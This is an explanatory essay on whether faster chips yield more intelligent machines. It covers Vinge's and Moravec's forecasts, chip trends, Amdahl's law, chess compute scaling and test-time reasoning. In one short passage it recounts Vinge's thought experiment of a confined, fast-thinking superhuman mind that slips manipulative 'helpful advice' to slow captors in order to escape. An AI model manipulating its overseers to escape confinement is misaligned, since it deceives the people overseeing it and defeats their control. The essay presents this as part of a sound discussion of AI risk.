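# Do faster chips make smarter machines, and can machines be dangerous below human-level intelligence?

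## Two separate claims about speed, intelligence and danger

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do with their minds, such as recognizing speech, translating a letter or playing chess. These machines run on computer chips, which have improved at a fairly steady rate since the 1960s. Many people conclude that because chips keep getting faster, machines must keep getting more intelligent. People who believe this often also believe that machines become dangerous only once they match human intelligence.

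If intelligence rises with chip speed and danger starts at the human level, then anyone who knows how fast chips improve and how much computing a brain does can estimate when the danger will begin. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, made a well-known forecast of this sort. But neither belief implies the other, so a person can hold either one and reject the other.

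### Speed, compute and capability

A chip's speed is the number of arithmetic operations it completes each second, usually given in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. Compute is the total number of operations that go into a job. A faster chip does the same job in less time. GPT-3, a text-writing program that OpenAI built in 2020, took two weeks to train. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Colossus, a far larger cluster of chips owned by xAI, could do the same job in under two hours. Both runs would use the same compute and produce the same program.

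During training, a computer uses examples to adjust a model's internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) described how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained Sphinx II, a speech recognizer they demonstrated in 1992, on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. He pointed out that customers who buy such software get a copy that already works. A phone that turns a voicemail into text is doing inference with a model that someone else trained once, on bigger machines.

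Capability is a system's measured performance on a stated task. For a dictation program, it might be the share of words it gets right in a noisy kitchen. A narrow system, such as a pocket calculator, does only one kind of task. Such a system can far outperform people at its task. According to Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, the rare people with a gift for mental arithmetic calculate perhaps 100 times as fast as the average person, and computers calculate millions or billions of times as fast.

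Human-level intelligence is a much broader standard. It means performing at least as well as a typical person on nearly all mental tasks. An ordinary office assistant, for example, answers the phone, makes sense of a badly written letter, notices that two appointments clash and guesses which visitor would mind rescheduling more. A human-level machine would have to match the assistant at all of these tasks, and at most of the mental tasks the assistant does outside work.

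### How fast chips improve

The trend in chips is usually called Moore's law. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, each giving the number of components on a chip at the lowest cost per component. He extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975, which meant a doubling every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore, by then at Intel, slowed the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years. The definition in Intel's *Press Kit* on the law includes a condition that people tend to omit, that the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost." The law describes the number of components on a chip, not intelligence or, strictly speaking, speed.

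In that original sense the law is fading. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, has been getting smaller density gains from each new generation of its manufacturing process. A doubling would be a 100% gain, but the journalist Anton Shilov, in *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, put the gain at around 30% for the generation called N3, 15% for its successor N2, and 7% to 10% for A16. TSMC expects A14, due in 2028, to do somewhat better, with over 20% more logic density than N2.

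AI chips have sped up anyway, and faster than Moore's two-year doubling. Most of them descend from graphics processors, which do many small calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) gathered the specifications of 102 Nvidia datacenter chips from 2007 to 2025 and fitted growth curves to them. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic, in which each number is stored in sixteen binary digits, doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 62% a year. Speed in the more precise 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.67 years.

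Much of this came from specialization. Nvidia added circuits that do little except multiply tables of numbers, which is most of what an AI model needs. It also built chips that work with less precise numbers, since halving the digits roughly doubles the speed. That second source of gains is running out, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, because common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Changes in precision also make headline speed figures easy to inflate. Under "Huang's law," named after Nvidia's chief executive, the company's chips improved a thousandfold in eight years, but that figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on an old chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a new one. Del Sozzo and colleagues reasonably reject that comparison because chipmakers can't keep halving the digits.

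Chips have also become more expensive, so performance per dollar has grown more slowly than performance per chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic grew about 41% a year over the whole period they studied. Epoch AI, which weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it and corrects for inflation, estimates growth of 49% a year since 2023, which means doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. But performance per dollar stayed almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For the period since the early 2010s, Epoch AI puts the doubling time nearer two and a half years.

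These are all theoretical peak speeds. A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and memory speed in Nvidia's chips has doubled only about every 3.4 years, so a fast processor can sit idle waiting for data. But compute can grow much faster than chips improve, because developers can buy more chips and run them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, compared with 1.49 times a year for chip performance per dollar, so a forecast based only on chips would have missed most of that growth.

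### The forecast from hardware

Vinge wrote his essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, and he called that event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it. He saw four routes: computers might "wake up," large networks might do so, people might become so closely linked to computers as to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three depended largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and "based largely on this trend" he forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised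 if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge did not think fast chips would be enough to produce intelligent machines. He expected writing the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts," so he thought intelligent machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. He also doubted that speed alone could turn a lesser mind into a human one, giving the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed. He saw brain-level hardware as close to a precondition, and used the hardware trend to estimate when researchers would have it.

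Vinge reported that participants in a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, disagreed widely about how much hardware would match the brain. One minority held that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume, which could leave the computers short by a factor of ten billion.

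The two minorities differed by a factor of up to ten million. If computers double in power every 18 months, a thousandfold shortfall takes about 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold shortfall about 50, so near-total ignorance about the brain looks like only a 35-year disagreement about the date. The calculation works only if the doubling continues, and Vinge granted that it might not. He wrote that if the brain turned out to be as powerful as the larger shortfall implies, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists, under 2007, a talk he gave on that possibility.

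Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. He expected machines costing about $1,000 to have that much power during the 2020s.

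Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weak step, because it works only if the rest of the brain computes about as much per cubic centimeter as the retina does. Moravec also acknowledged that his figure comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. His estimate assumed very efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of a thousand or so neurons do together, and somebody would still have to produce those programs.

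Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well, though. Epoch AI's figure for the AI chips sold at the end of 2025 works out to roughly 90 trillion 16-bit operations a second for every $1,000, or 90 million MIPS if each operation counts as one instruction. That conversion is loose, and $1,000 pays for only a small fraction of one of these chips. Still, the raw computing power Moravec asked for arrived about when he said it would, which doesn't settle whether intelligence comes with it.

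Moravec wrote that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware. His chapter *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power." As evidence, he wrote that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers, short of money, kept buying cheaper machines of about 1 MIPS, and their programs made little headway. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs began to read text and recognize speech.

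The timing fits Moravec's thesis. But as he described, researchers in the same years were replacing hand-written rules with programs that learned from examples. Hardware and method changed together, so we can't separate their effects from this history alone. The history also counts against inferring intelligence directly from chip speed, because for thirty years chips got much faster while AI programs got almost none of the benefit.

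### The two arguments

Set out as premises and conclusion, the first claim is an argument from speed:

1. Chips keep getting faster.
2. Whenever chips get faster, machines become more intelligent.
3. Therefore machines must keep getting more intelligent.

The second is an argument from a threshold:

1. Machines are below human-level intelligence.
2. A machine is dangerous only if it has reached human-level intelligence.
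3. Therefore machines are not yet dangerous.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion must reject a premise. The arguments share no premises, and all four combinations of true and false are possible. If faster chips do bring smarter machines, but a crude voice imitator ruins people long before any machine reaches human level, only the speed argument holds. If chips keep improving while machines stay as limited as they are now, and those machines prove harmless, only the threshold argument holds. If both arguments are sound, the timetable follows. If both are wrong, machines would stop improving and still do damage.

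Vinge came close to holding the two together. His gravest fears, up to human extinction, were about superhuman machines, and he thought that a future with very powerful hardware in which nothing ever woke up would probably look like "a golden age." But he still expected lesser machines to have consequences, with automation taking over higher and higher levels of work on the way to the Singularity until mass technological unemployment finally became real.

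The speed argument's second premise is the one to test. It holds only if AI developers get the extra speed, the extra compute improves a measured capability, and gains on particular tasks add up to something as broad as intelligence. The first of these steps failed during Moravec's thirty lean years. Testing the other two requires evidence from systems in which researchers can separate the effects of speed, methods and data.

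The threshold argument also depends on its second premise, that machines below human level cannot be dangerous. Narrow systems are the clearer test of it, because the first premise, that machines are below human level, is plainly true of a program that only transcribes speech. For the most capable general systems, the first premise is open to dispute, and it could become false for all of them. One narrow system that does serious harm is enough to refute the second premise as it stands, and AI researchers who met at Asilomar, California, in 2009 were already discussing such harms. A defender could retreat to a weaker version, that machines below human level can hurt individuals and institutions but cannot cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or more. A case of fraud by voice imitation would not refute that version.

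## What a faster chip changes when the program stays the same

The most direct test of the speed argument is to run the same program on a faster chip. A program is a fixed list of steps, so the faster chip reaches the same answer in less time. If a spreadsheet has a mistake in its tax formula, a new laptop will calculate the same wrong tax as an old one, only sooner.

A faster chip doesn't help a program that looks in the wrong place. Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* gives the example of two computers trying to solve x + 2 = 5. The world's fastest supercomputer runs a program that tries only negative numbers, while a pocket calculator starts at 0 and adds 1 after each failure. The calculator reaches 3 on its fourth try, but the supercomputer never does. At a trillion guesses a second, the supercomputer would try about 30 billion billion numbers in a year,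 each further from the answer than the last.

If the two machines swap programs, the supercomputer finds the answer almost instantly. Speed therefore helps a lot when a program uses a sound method, but someone has to supply that method.

### The same model at a higher speed

AI companies now sell extra speed. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a fast mode that produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens a second for a higher price. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, customers get the same model in a faster configuration, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities." The faster configuration may not involve a faster chip, but it still shows the effect of speed alone, because the model's internal numbers are the same. Two replies to the same question can differ because language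 models usually choose their words partly at random, but this also happens at the standard speed.

In August 2026, OpenAI began offering its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras chips at up to 14 times the standard speed, according to its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). Cerebras had tested the fast and standard versions on July 31 using GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from paid knowledge work. Writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, Er (2026) reported no loss of quality. Er also claimed no improvement, although Cerebras sells the chips and would have had every reason to advertise one. Speedups like this don't depend on one manufacturer. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra also has an Ultrafast mode, which runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and produces tokens up to 8 times faster than the standard mode, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra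 Ultrafast*.

In the Cerebras test, though, whole tasks finished only 5.6 times faster.

### Why the whole job speeds up less than the chip

Part of the gap between 14 and 5.6 may come from the way the companies measured. The larger figure is a maximum for producing tokens, and the smaller one describes complete tasks under particular settings. But some gap is what Amdahl's law predicts. The law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If the part that improves took up a fraction p of the original time, and now runs s times as fast, then

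speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 seconds, and a new chip runs 80 seconds of that work 10 times faster. That part now takes 8 seconds and the rest still takes 20, so the whole job takes 28 seconds, which is about 3.6 times faster. If the chip ran that part 100 times faster, the job would still take 20.8 seconds. Even an infinitely fast chip could not get the job below 20 seconds, so the speedup can't exceed a factor of five.

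The law also works in reverse, to estimate how much of the original time went to writing. If GPT-5.6 Sol did write 14 times faster throughout the GDPval test, writing had taken about 88% of that time. The other 12% would have gone to work such as running other programs and sending data over the network. Even instant writing would then have made the tasks less than nine times faster.

When OpenAI gave its coding tool, Codex, a much faster model, delays in the surrounding software became noticeable. To fix a bug, the model chooses an action, the user's computer carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This cycle often repeats dozens of times. Earlier models such as GPT-5 wrote about 65 tokens a second, slowly enough to hide delays in the software that passed these messages along. The new model wrote nearly 1,000. Yu and Nathan (2026) explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with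 WebSockets in the Responses API* that users now had to wait for the ordinary processors handling their requests before they could use the chips running the model. The software was reprocessing the whole conversation at every step. OpenAI rewrote it to keep a connection open and reuse earlier work, which made the full cycle up to 40% faster.

### The memory limit

A similar bottleneck exists inside the chip. A language model handles a request in two stages, called prefill and decode. During prefill, it reads all the tokens in the prompt together. The chip can fetch one of the model's internal numbers from memory and use it on every token in the prompt, so the limit is how fast the chip does arithmetic. During decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the model's numbers again for every token, so the limit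 is how fast memory can deliver them.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this with a formula called the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is the number of bytes its memory delivers each second, and I is the number of operations the program performs on each byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A program therefore has to perform about 300 operations on each byte to reach the chip's peak speed.

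A model writing a single reply performs about one arithmetic operation per byte read from memory, because each 16-bit number occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. That leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Companies recover much of it by writing replies to many users at once, so the chip can fetch the model's numbers once for all of them. But each conversation also has its own key-value cache, a stored record of the tokens so far, which the chip must read separately at every step.

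Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *SPAD*, simulated H100 chips running BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion internal numbers. When they halved the chips' arithmetic capacity, each step of writing took only 22% longer. Doubling the weaker chip's arithmetic capacity would therefore make writing only 1.22 times as fast. Reading the prompt showed the opposite pattern, taking only 17% longer when they cut memory speed by 40%.

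These results matter for the speed argument because memory speed has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) expect the gap to keep widening.

Making memory faster speeds up writing by a smaller factor. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a rough rule that writing speed grows with the cube root of memory speed, so memory has to become eight times faster for writing to become twice as fast. This is because companies split a large model across many chips to make it write quickly, and those chips must exchange results for every token. Each exchange carries a fixed delay that faster memory doesn't shorten. Under the same rule, writing speed falls with the square root of the model's size, so a model a quarter as big writes twice as fast.

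### Speed from a smaller model

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark in February 2026, it changed both the chip and the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes Codex-Spark as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's main coding model at the time. Codex-Spark runs on chips made by Cerebras, which are the size of a whole silicon wafer and have 44 gigabytes of very fast memory built in, so the model's weights don't have to travel in from outside the chip. On this hardware it writes more than 1,000 tokens a second.

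The smaller model, Codex-Spark, is weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex on at least one test. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* gives their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of software engineering, as 58.4% and 77.3%. On SWE-Bench Pro, another such test, the two scored about the same, and Codex-Spark needed two or three minutes for tasks that took GPT-5.3-Codex 15 to 17.

The chip is an unlikely cause of the 19-point gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol later ran on Cerebras hardware with no reported loss of quality. Codex-Spark's size is a more likely cause. Its working style may also have contributed, because OpenAI tuned it to make small edits and to skip automatic tests unless the user asks for them. Although Codex-Spark wrote about 15 times as fast as GPT-5, OpenAI found no plausible chance that it would reach the company's threshold for high capability in cybersecurity or biology.

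### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge doubted that speed alone could raise a dog's mind to the human level, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The sped-up dog would have far more thoughts in a day, but they would all be a dog's thoughts, just as the supercomputer's guesses were all negative numbers. He added that a dog's mind might do something different if someone "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up, but that would mean changing the program.

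Vinge's dog example appeals to intuition, and it isn't conclusive. Dogs learn, and learning changes a mind's program. His answer therefore assumes a limit to what a dog's brain can learn, however long it has. That seems plausible, but he gave no argument for it.

Vinge used the dog example to distinguish two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity is something more than "cranking up the clock speed," though he admitted he couldn't say precisely what. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the Singularity.

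Yet Vinge didn't consider the weak kind safe. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results without danger. Vinge asked readers to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the captors. Over several of those years, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to escape.

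### When speed does add power

Vinge's example of a prisoner who thinks much faster than his captors is the best answer to his example of a sped-up dog. Speed is useless unless a mind can already do the job, in which case it gives real power. A competent lawyer who could do a month's reading between two questions in court would win cases they now lose, without becoming any wiser.

Some tasks can be done only above a certain speed. A live interpreter has to deliver each sentence before the speaker has gone far into the next, so a program that needs ten minutes to translate one minute of speech can't interpret, however good its translations are. The same program can interpret on a chip that runs the whole program twenty times faster, with every word of the translation unchanged. OpenAI's examples for Ultrafast include solving a customer's problem during a phone call and finding the cause of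 a system failure while the failure is still going on.

When a task has a deadline, a system's capability depends partly on its speed, so a deadline can reverse the ranking of two systems. If each SWE-Bench Pro task had a five-minute limit, Codex-Spark would usually finish and GPT-5.3-Codex usually wouldn't, so the smaller model, Codex-Spark, would probably score higher.

This reply shows that a faster chip can make a machine more capable, but it doesn't show that machines become more intelligent whenever chips get faster. Once the interpreting program keeps up with the speaker, a further tenfold speedup doesn't change the quality of its translations. The reply also depends on the system already being able to do the work, given enough time. The interpreting program could already translate, and Vinge's prisoner already had a human mind.

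It also assumes that the rest of the job can keep pace. If the captors take an hour to bring the prisoner a piece of information, the prisoner waits for what feels like 114 years. A very fast mind designing a drug would face the same kind of delay while it waited for cells to grow in a laboratory. Amdahl's law applies to minds as well, so the outside world often limits how much a faster mind can speed up the whole job.

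A faster chip gives a better answer, rather than just an earlier one, only if somebody uses the time it saves for more search or longer reasoning on each question, or for training a better model.

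## Spending speed on each answer: game search and longer reasoning

Chess programs were among the first to use extra speed to find better answers, and their improvement is easy to measure because they play rated opponents. A chess program looks ahead to positions that could arise and scores each one by how likely it is to lead to a win.

### How a program searches a game

The program lists every legal move it has, every reply the opponent could make to each move, its own answers to each reply, and so on. These possibilities form a tree, and programmers call each level, which is one move by one player, a ply. At a chosen depth the program stops and scores the positions it has reached, perhaps by counting the pieces left on each side. Then it works backward through the tree. On the opponent's turns it assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and on its own turns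 it picks the move with the best score.

Searching deeper helps because a position's score can be misleading. A program that searches one ply ahead will take a defended pawn with its queen, since that leaves it a pawn up. If it searches two plies ahead, it finds the reply that captures the queen.

Each extra ply multiplies the work. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at every turn, where looking four plies ahead means scoring 10,000 positions and looking six plies ahead means scoring a million. In general, a game with b moves at each turn has b^d positions at a depth of d plies. In the ten-move game, a machine ten times as fast can therefore search one ply deeper, and a machine a hundred times as fast can search two plies deeper. Programs can reduce the number of positions to score with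 shortcuts, such as dropping a move as soon as they find one reply that refutes it, but each ply still multiplies the work.

The computing pioneer Alan Turing devised a chess program before any computer could run it, so he worked out its moves by hand. Each move took him 15 to 30 minutes, and the program looked only two moves ahead. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2017 computer would need less than five milliseconds per move, which makes it at least 180,000 times as fast as Turing. In the ten-move game, a 180,000-fold speedup would let a program search about five plies deeper.

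The simplest case is a search through every combination of a string of bits. A bit is either 0 or 1, so each added bit doubles the number of combinations. In Mind Matters' *Moore or Less*, the engineer Robert J. Marks imagines a computer that can search all the combinations of 100,000 bits in a year. A computer twice as fast could search all the combinations of 100,001 bits in a year, spending half the year on those with the extra bit set to 0 and half on those with it set to 1. Forty doublings would make the computer about a trillion times as fast, but it could still search only 100,040 bits in a year.

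No real computer could search 100,000 bits, and starting from such a large number makes the gain look smaller than it often is. A machine that can search 40 bits would reach 80 after the same forty doublings. Whether faster computers help search only marginally, as Marks concludes, depends on how much each extra step helps, which researchers have measured in chess.

### What ten times the compute bought in chess and Go

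Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, a scale on which a fixed gap in points means a fixed expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%.

Thompson and colleagues collected records of chess programs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program first played full games on an IBM mainframe, to 2019. They used games against people up to 2006. By then programs had become too strong for human opponents, so for later years they used games between programs at the World Computer Chess Championship. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of 31 programs against the logarithm of their compute, measured in chess positions per second. Each tenfold increase in compute went with 242 more rating points.

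On a logarithmic scale, a doubling of compute is about 0.301 of a tenfold increase, so it adds 0.301 × 242, or about 73 points. If this trend holds, a program should score about 60% against a copy of itself with half the compute, compared with 50% against an equal opponent.

A program gains 73 points each time its number of computers doubles, so each gain takes twice as many additional computers as the one before. If it starts on one computer, it needs one more for the first 73 points, two more for the next 73, and 512 more for the tenth gain.

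A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used this pattern to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. Computer chess ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. The post concluded that if designing machines is like playing chess, smarter designers would produce only steady progress.

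That argument holds only if rating points are the right measure of ability, and they may not be. In the Elo formula, each gain of a given number of points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. On the line Thompson and colleagues fitted, roughly tripling the compute doubles the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Measured in odds, chess programs have also improved exponentially, though more slowly than their hardware. There is no agreed unit for intelligence, so any claim of diminishing returns depends partly on the choice of scale.

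Weather forecasting has a more natural scale, because its errors are measured in degrees. The error in three-day US temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a third of a degree less error. These returns are small, but people who depend on forecasts have found them worth paying for.

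Go is much harder to search than chess. After one move by each player, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000. Even so, Thompson and colleagues found almost the same slope in Go, 246 rating points per tenfold increase in compute, across 104 results since 1990. But compute explained only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88% in chess. A typical chess program's rating was about 180 points from the trend line, and a typical Go program's was about 400 points from it. Two Go programs with equal compute could therefore differ by more than the average gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

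Better methods probably explain much of that scatter. In 2006, Go programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays many quick games from a position to the end and counts how often each side wins. Programs that had struggled to judge a Go position soon played like advanced amateurs on a small board. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined tree search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that it also used 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

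### Faster machines against better programs

Compute and methods improved over the same decades, so a fitted line can't separate their effects. A cleaner test is to run the same program on different machines. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first tried this with Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s. On a modern computer, Rebel lost all 1,000 games it played against a current version of Stockfish, a leading free chess program.

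The gap between two players can't be measured if one loses every game, so Hippke then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the 2021 version. Over the same eight years, the search speed of a good desktop processor rose about eightfold, from 10 million positions a second to 78 million. That speedup raised the old version's rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which tend to exaggerate differences because the program plays only against itself. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress and better programming the rest.

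Counted in doublings, hardware supplied about 38% of the gain, which is within that range. Better hardware was worth a factor of eight, or three doublings, and better programming a factor of 32, or five doublings. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the split could be different when programs have more time.

An earlier experiment, described in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), supports the same conclusion. Hippke ran the Stockfish 8 chess program with less and less compute to estimate how it would play on older machines. It reached Kasparov's level at the speed of an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. Three years after that date, Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to reach the same level. Desktop computers in 1994 were therefore already fast enough to play champion-level chess, but nobody knew how to write the program.

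The studies give fairly similar estimates of how much faster computation improves play. A gain of 189 points from an eightfold speedup is equivalent to about 210 points from a tenfold one, compared with Thompson and colleagues' 242 and the 200 that Deep Blue's engineers had planned on. The studies disagree more on how much of the total progress to attribute to compute, because their methods differ. Thompson and colleagues compared different programs on different machines. Programs with more compute were usually newer and tended to use better methods, so a line fitted to compute alone attributes both effects to compute. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that compute's share implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. Measuring compute in positions per second inflates that share further, because rewriting the code so that the same chip examines twice as many positions appears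 to double the compute.

The periods differ too. Compute in chess grew about a hundred-million-fold from 1957 to 2019 and eightfold over the eight years Hippke studied, so hardware could have contributed more over the longer period.

Hippke's test is more relevant to the argument that faster chips bring smarter machines, because it changes only the chip. Extra speed made the old program play better, but would still have left it well short of the newer one. Hardware's share may be higher than 38%, though, because the Stockfish team tests new versions by playing them against old ones, and faster machines get through more test games. Faster chips therefore contributed to some of the better programming, but neither study measures how much.

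### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A chess program can search deeper when it has more time. A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so it has to write more tokens to use more compute on a question. The extra computation that a developer or user adds when running the model is called test-time compute. Fast mode doesn't add any, since it produces the same tokens sooner.

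One way to use extra speed is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before it answers. To multiply 47 by 86, for instance, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 4,042. Each line becomes part of the text the model reads before writing the next, so it can build on results it couldn't have reached in one step. It can also find a mistake and start again.

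Another way is to let the model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, it has a chance 1 − p of being wrong. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them are wrong is (1 − p)^k. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, therefore write the chance of at least one right answer as

1 − (1 − p)^k

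A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 attempts. The next 100 attempts add only 24 percentage points, raising the chance to 87%. If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any k, so making more attempts on a faster chip doesn't help when the model has no chance of solving the problem, as with the supercomputer that tried only negative numbers.

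The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a model's average score in it overestimates how much repeated attempts help. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding on half the problems in a test and no chance on the others. The model's average score is 1%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts will solve 63% of the test. They would actually solve about 87% of the first group and none of the second, or 43% overall.

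Somebody also has to identify the right answer. If a model produces one correct answer in 100 and nobody can tell which it is, picking one at random brings the chance of being right back to 1%. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right result. Even a fairly good checker can fail. If it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred, then from 100 attempts at p = 1% it will typically accept two answers, one of them wrong.

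Repeated attempts therefore work best where checking is quick and reliable. A programmer can run code against a set of tests, and a proof-checking program can go through a formal proof line by line. 100 drafts of a business strategy are much harder to check, so using extra compute to produce them may not lead to a better choice of strategy.

### More thinking or more training

A company can use compute to make each answer longer or to train the model to reason better. Much of that training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

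The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), compared the returns from reinforcement learning and inference using two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both charts plot the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the training compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute.

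A second chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, fits this estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. Ord argues that companies could afford these increases only because they started from a very small amount, and that by late 2025 they had nearly run out of cheap increases. That would leave longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into better results. Unlike training, which a company pays for once per model, reasoning costs money every time somebody asks a question.

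Ord describes longer reasoning as giving a model more time to solve a problem rather than making it more intelligent. This is close to Vinge's distinction between a mind that runs faster and a mind that is better. If Ord is right, much of what looks like growing intelligence in recent models is the same ability applied for longer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that, where a model can solve a task at all, adding inference often improves results more per dollar than adding reinforcement learning. But it is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one much smaller-scale comparison that Epoch AI cites, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older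 one.

Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reasoning falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by about a factor of three in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Some of that decline may come from small models that do better on benchmarks than in real work.

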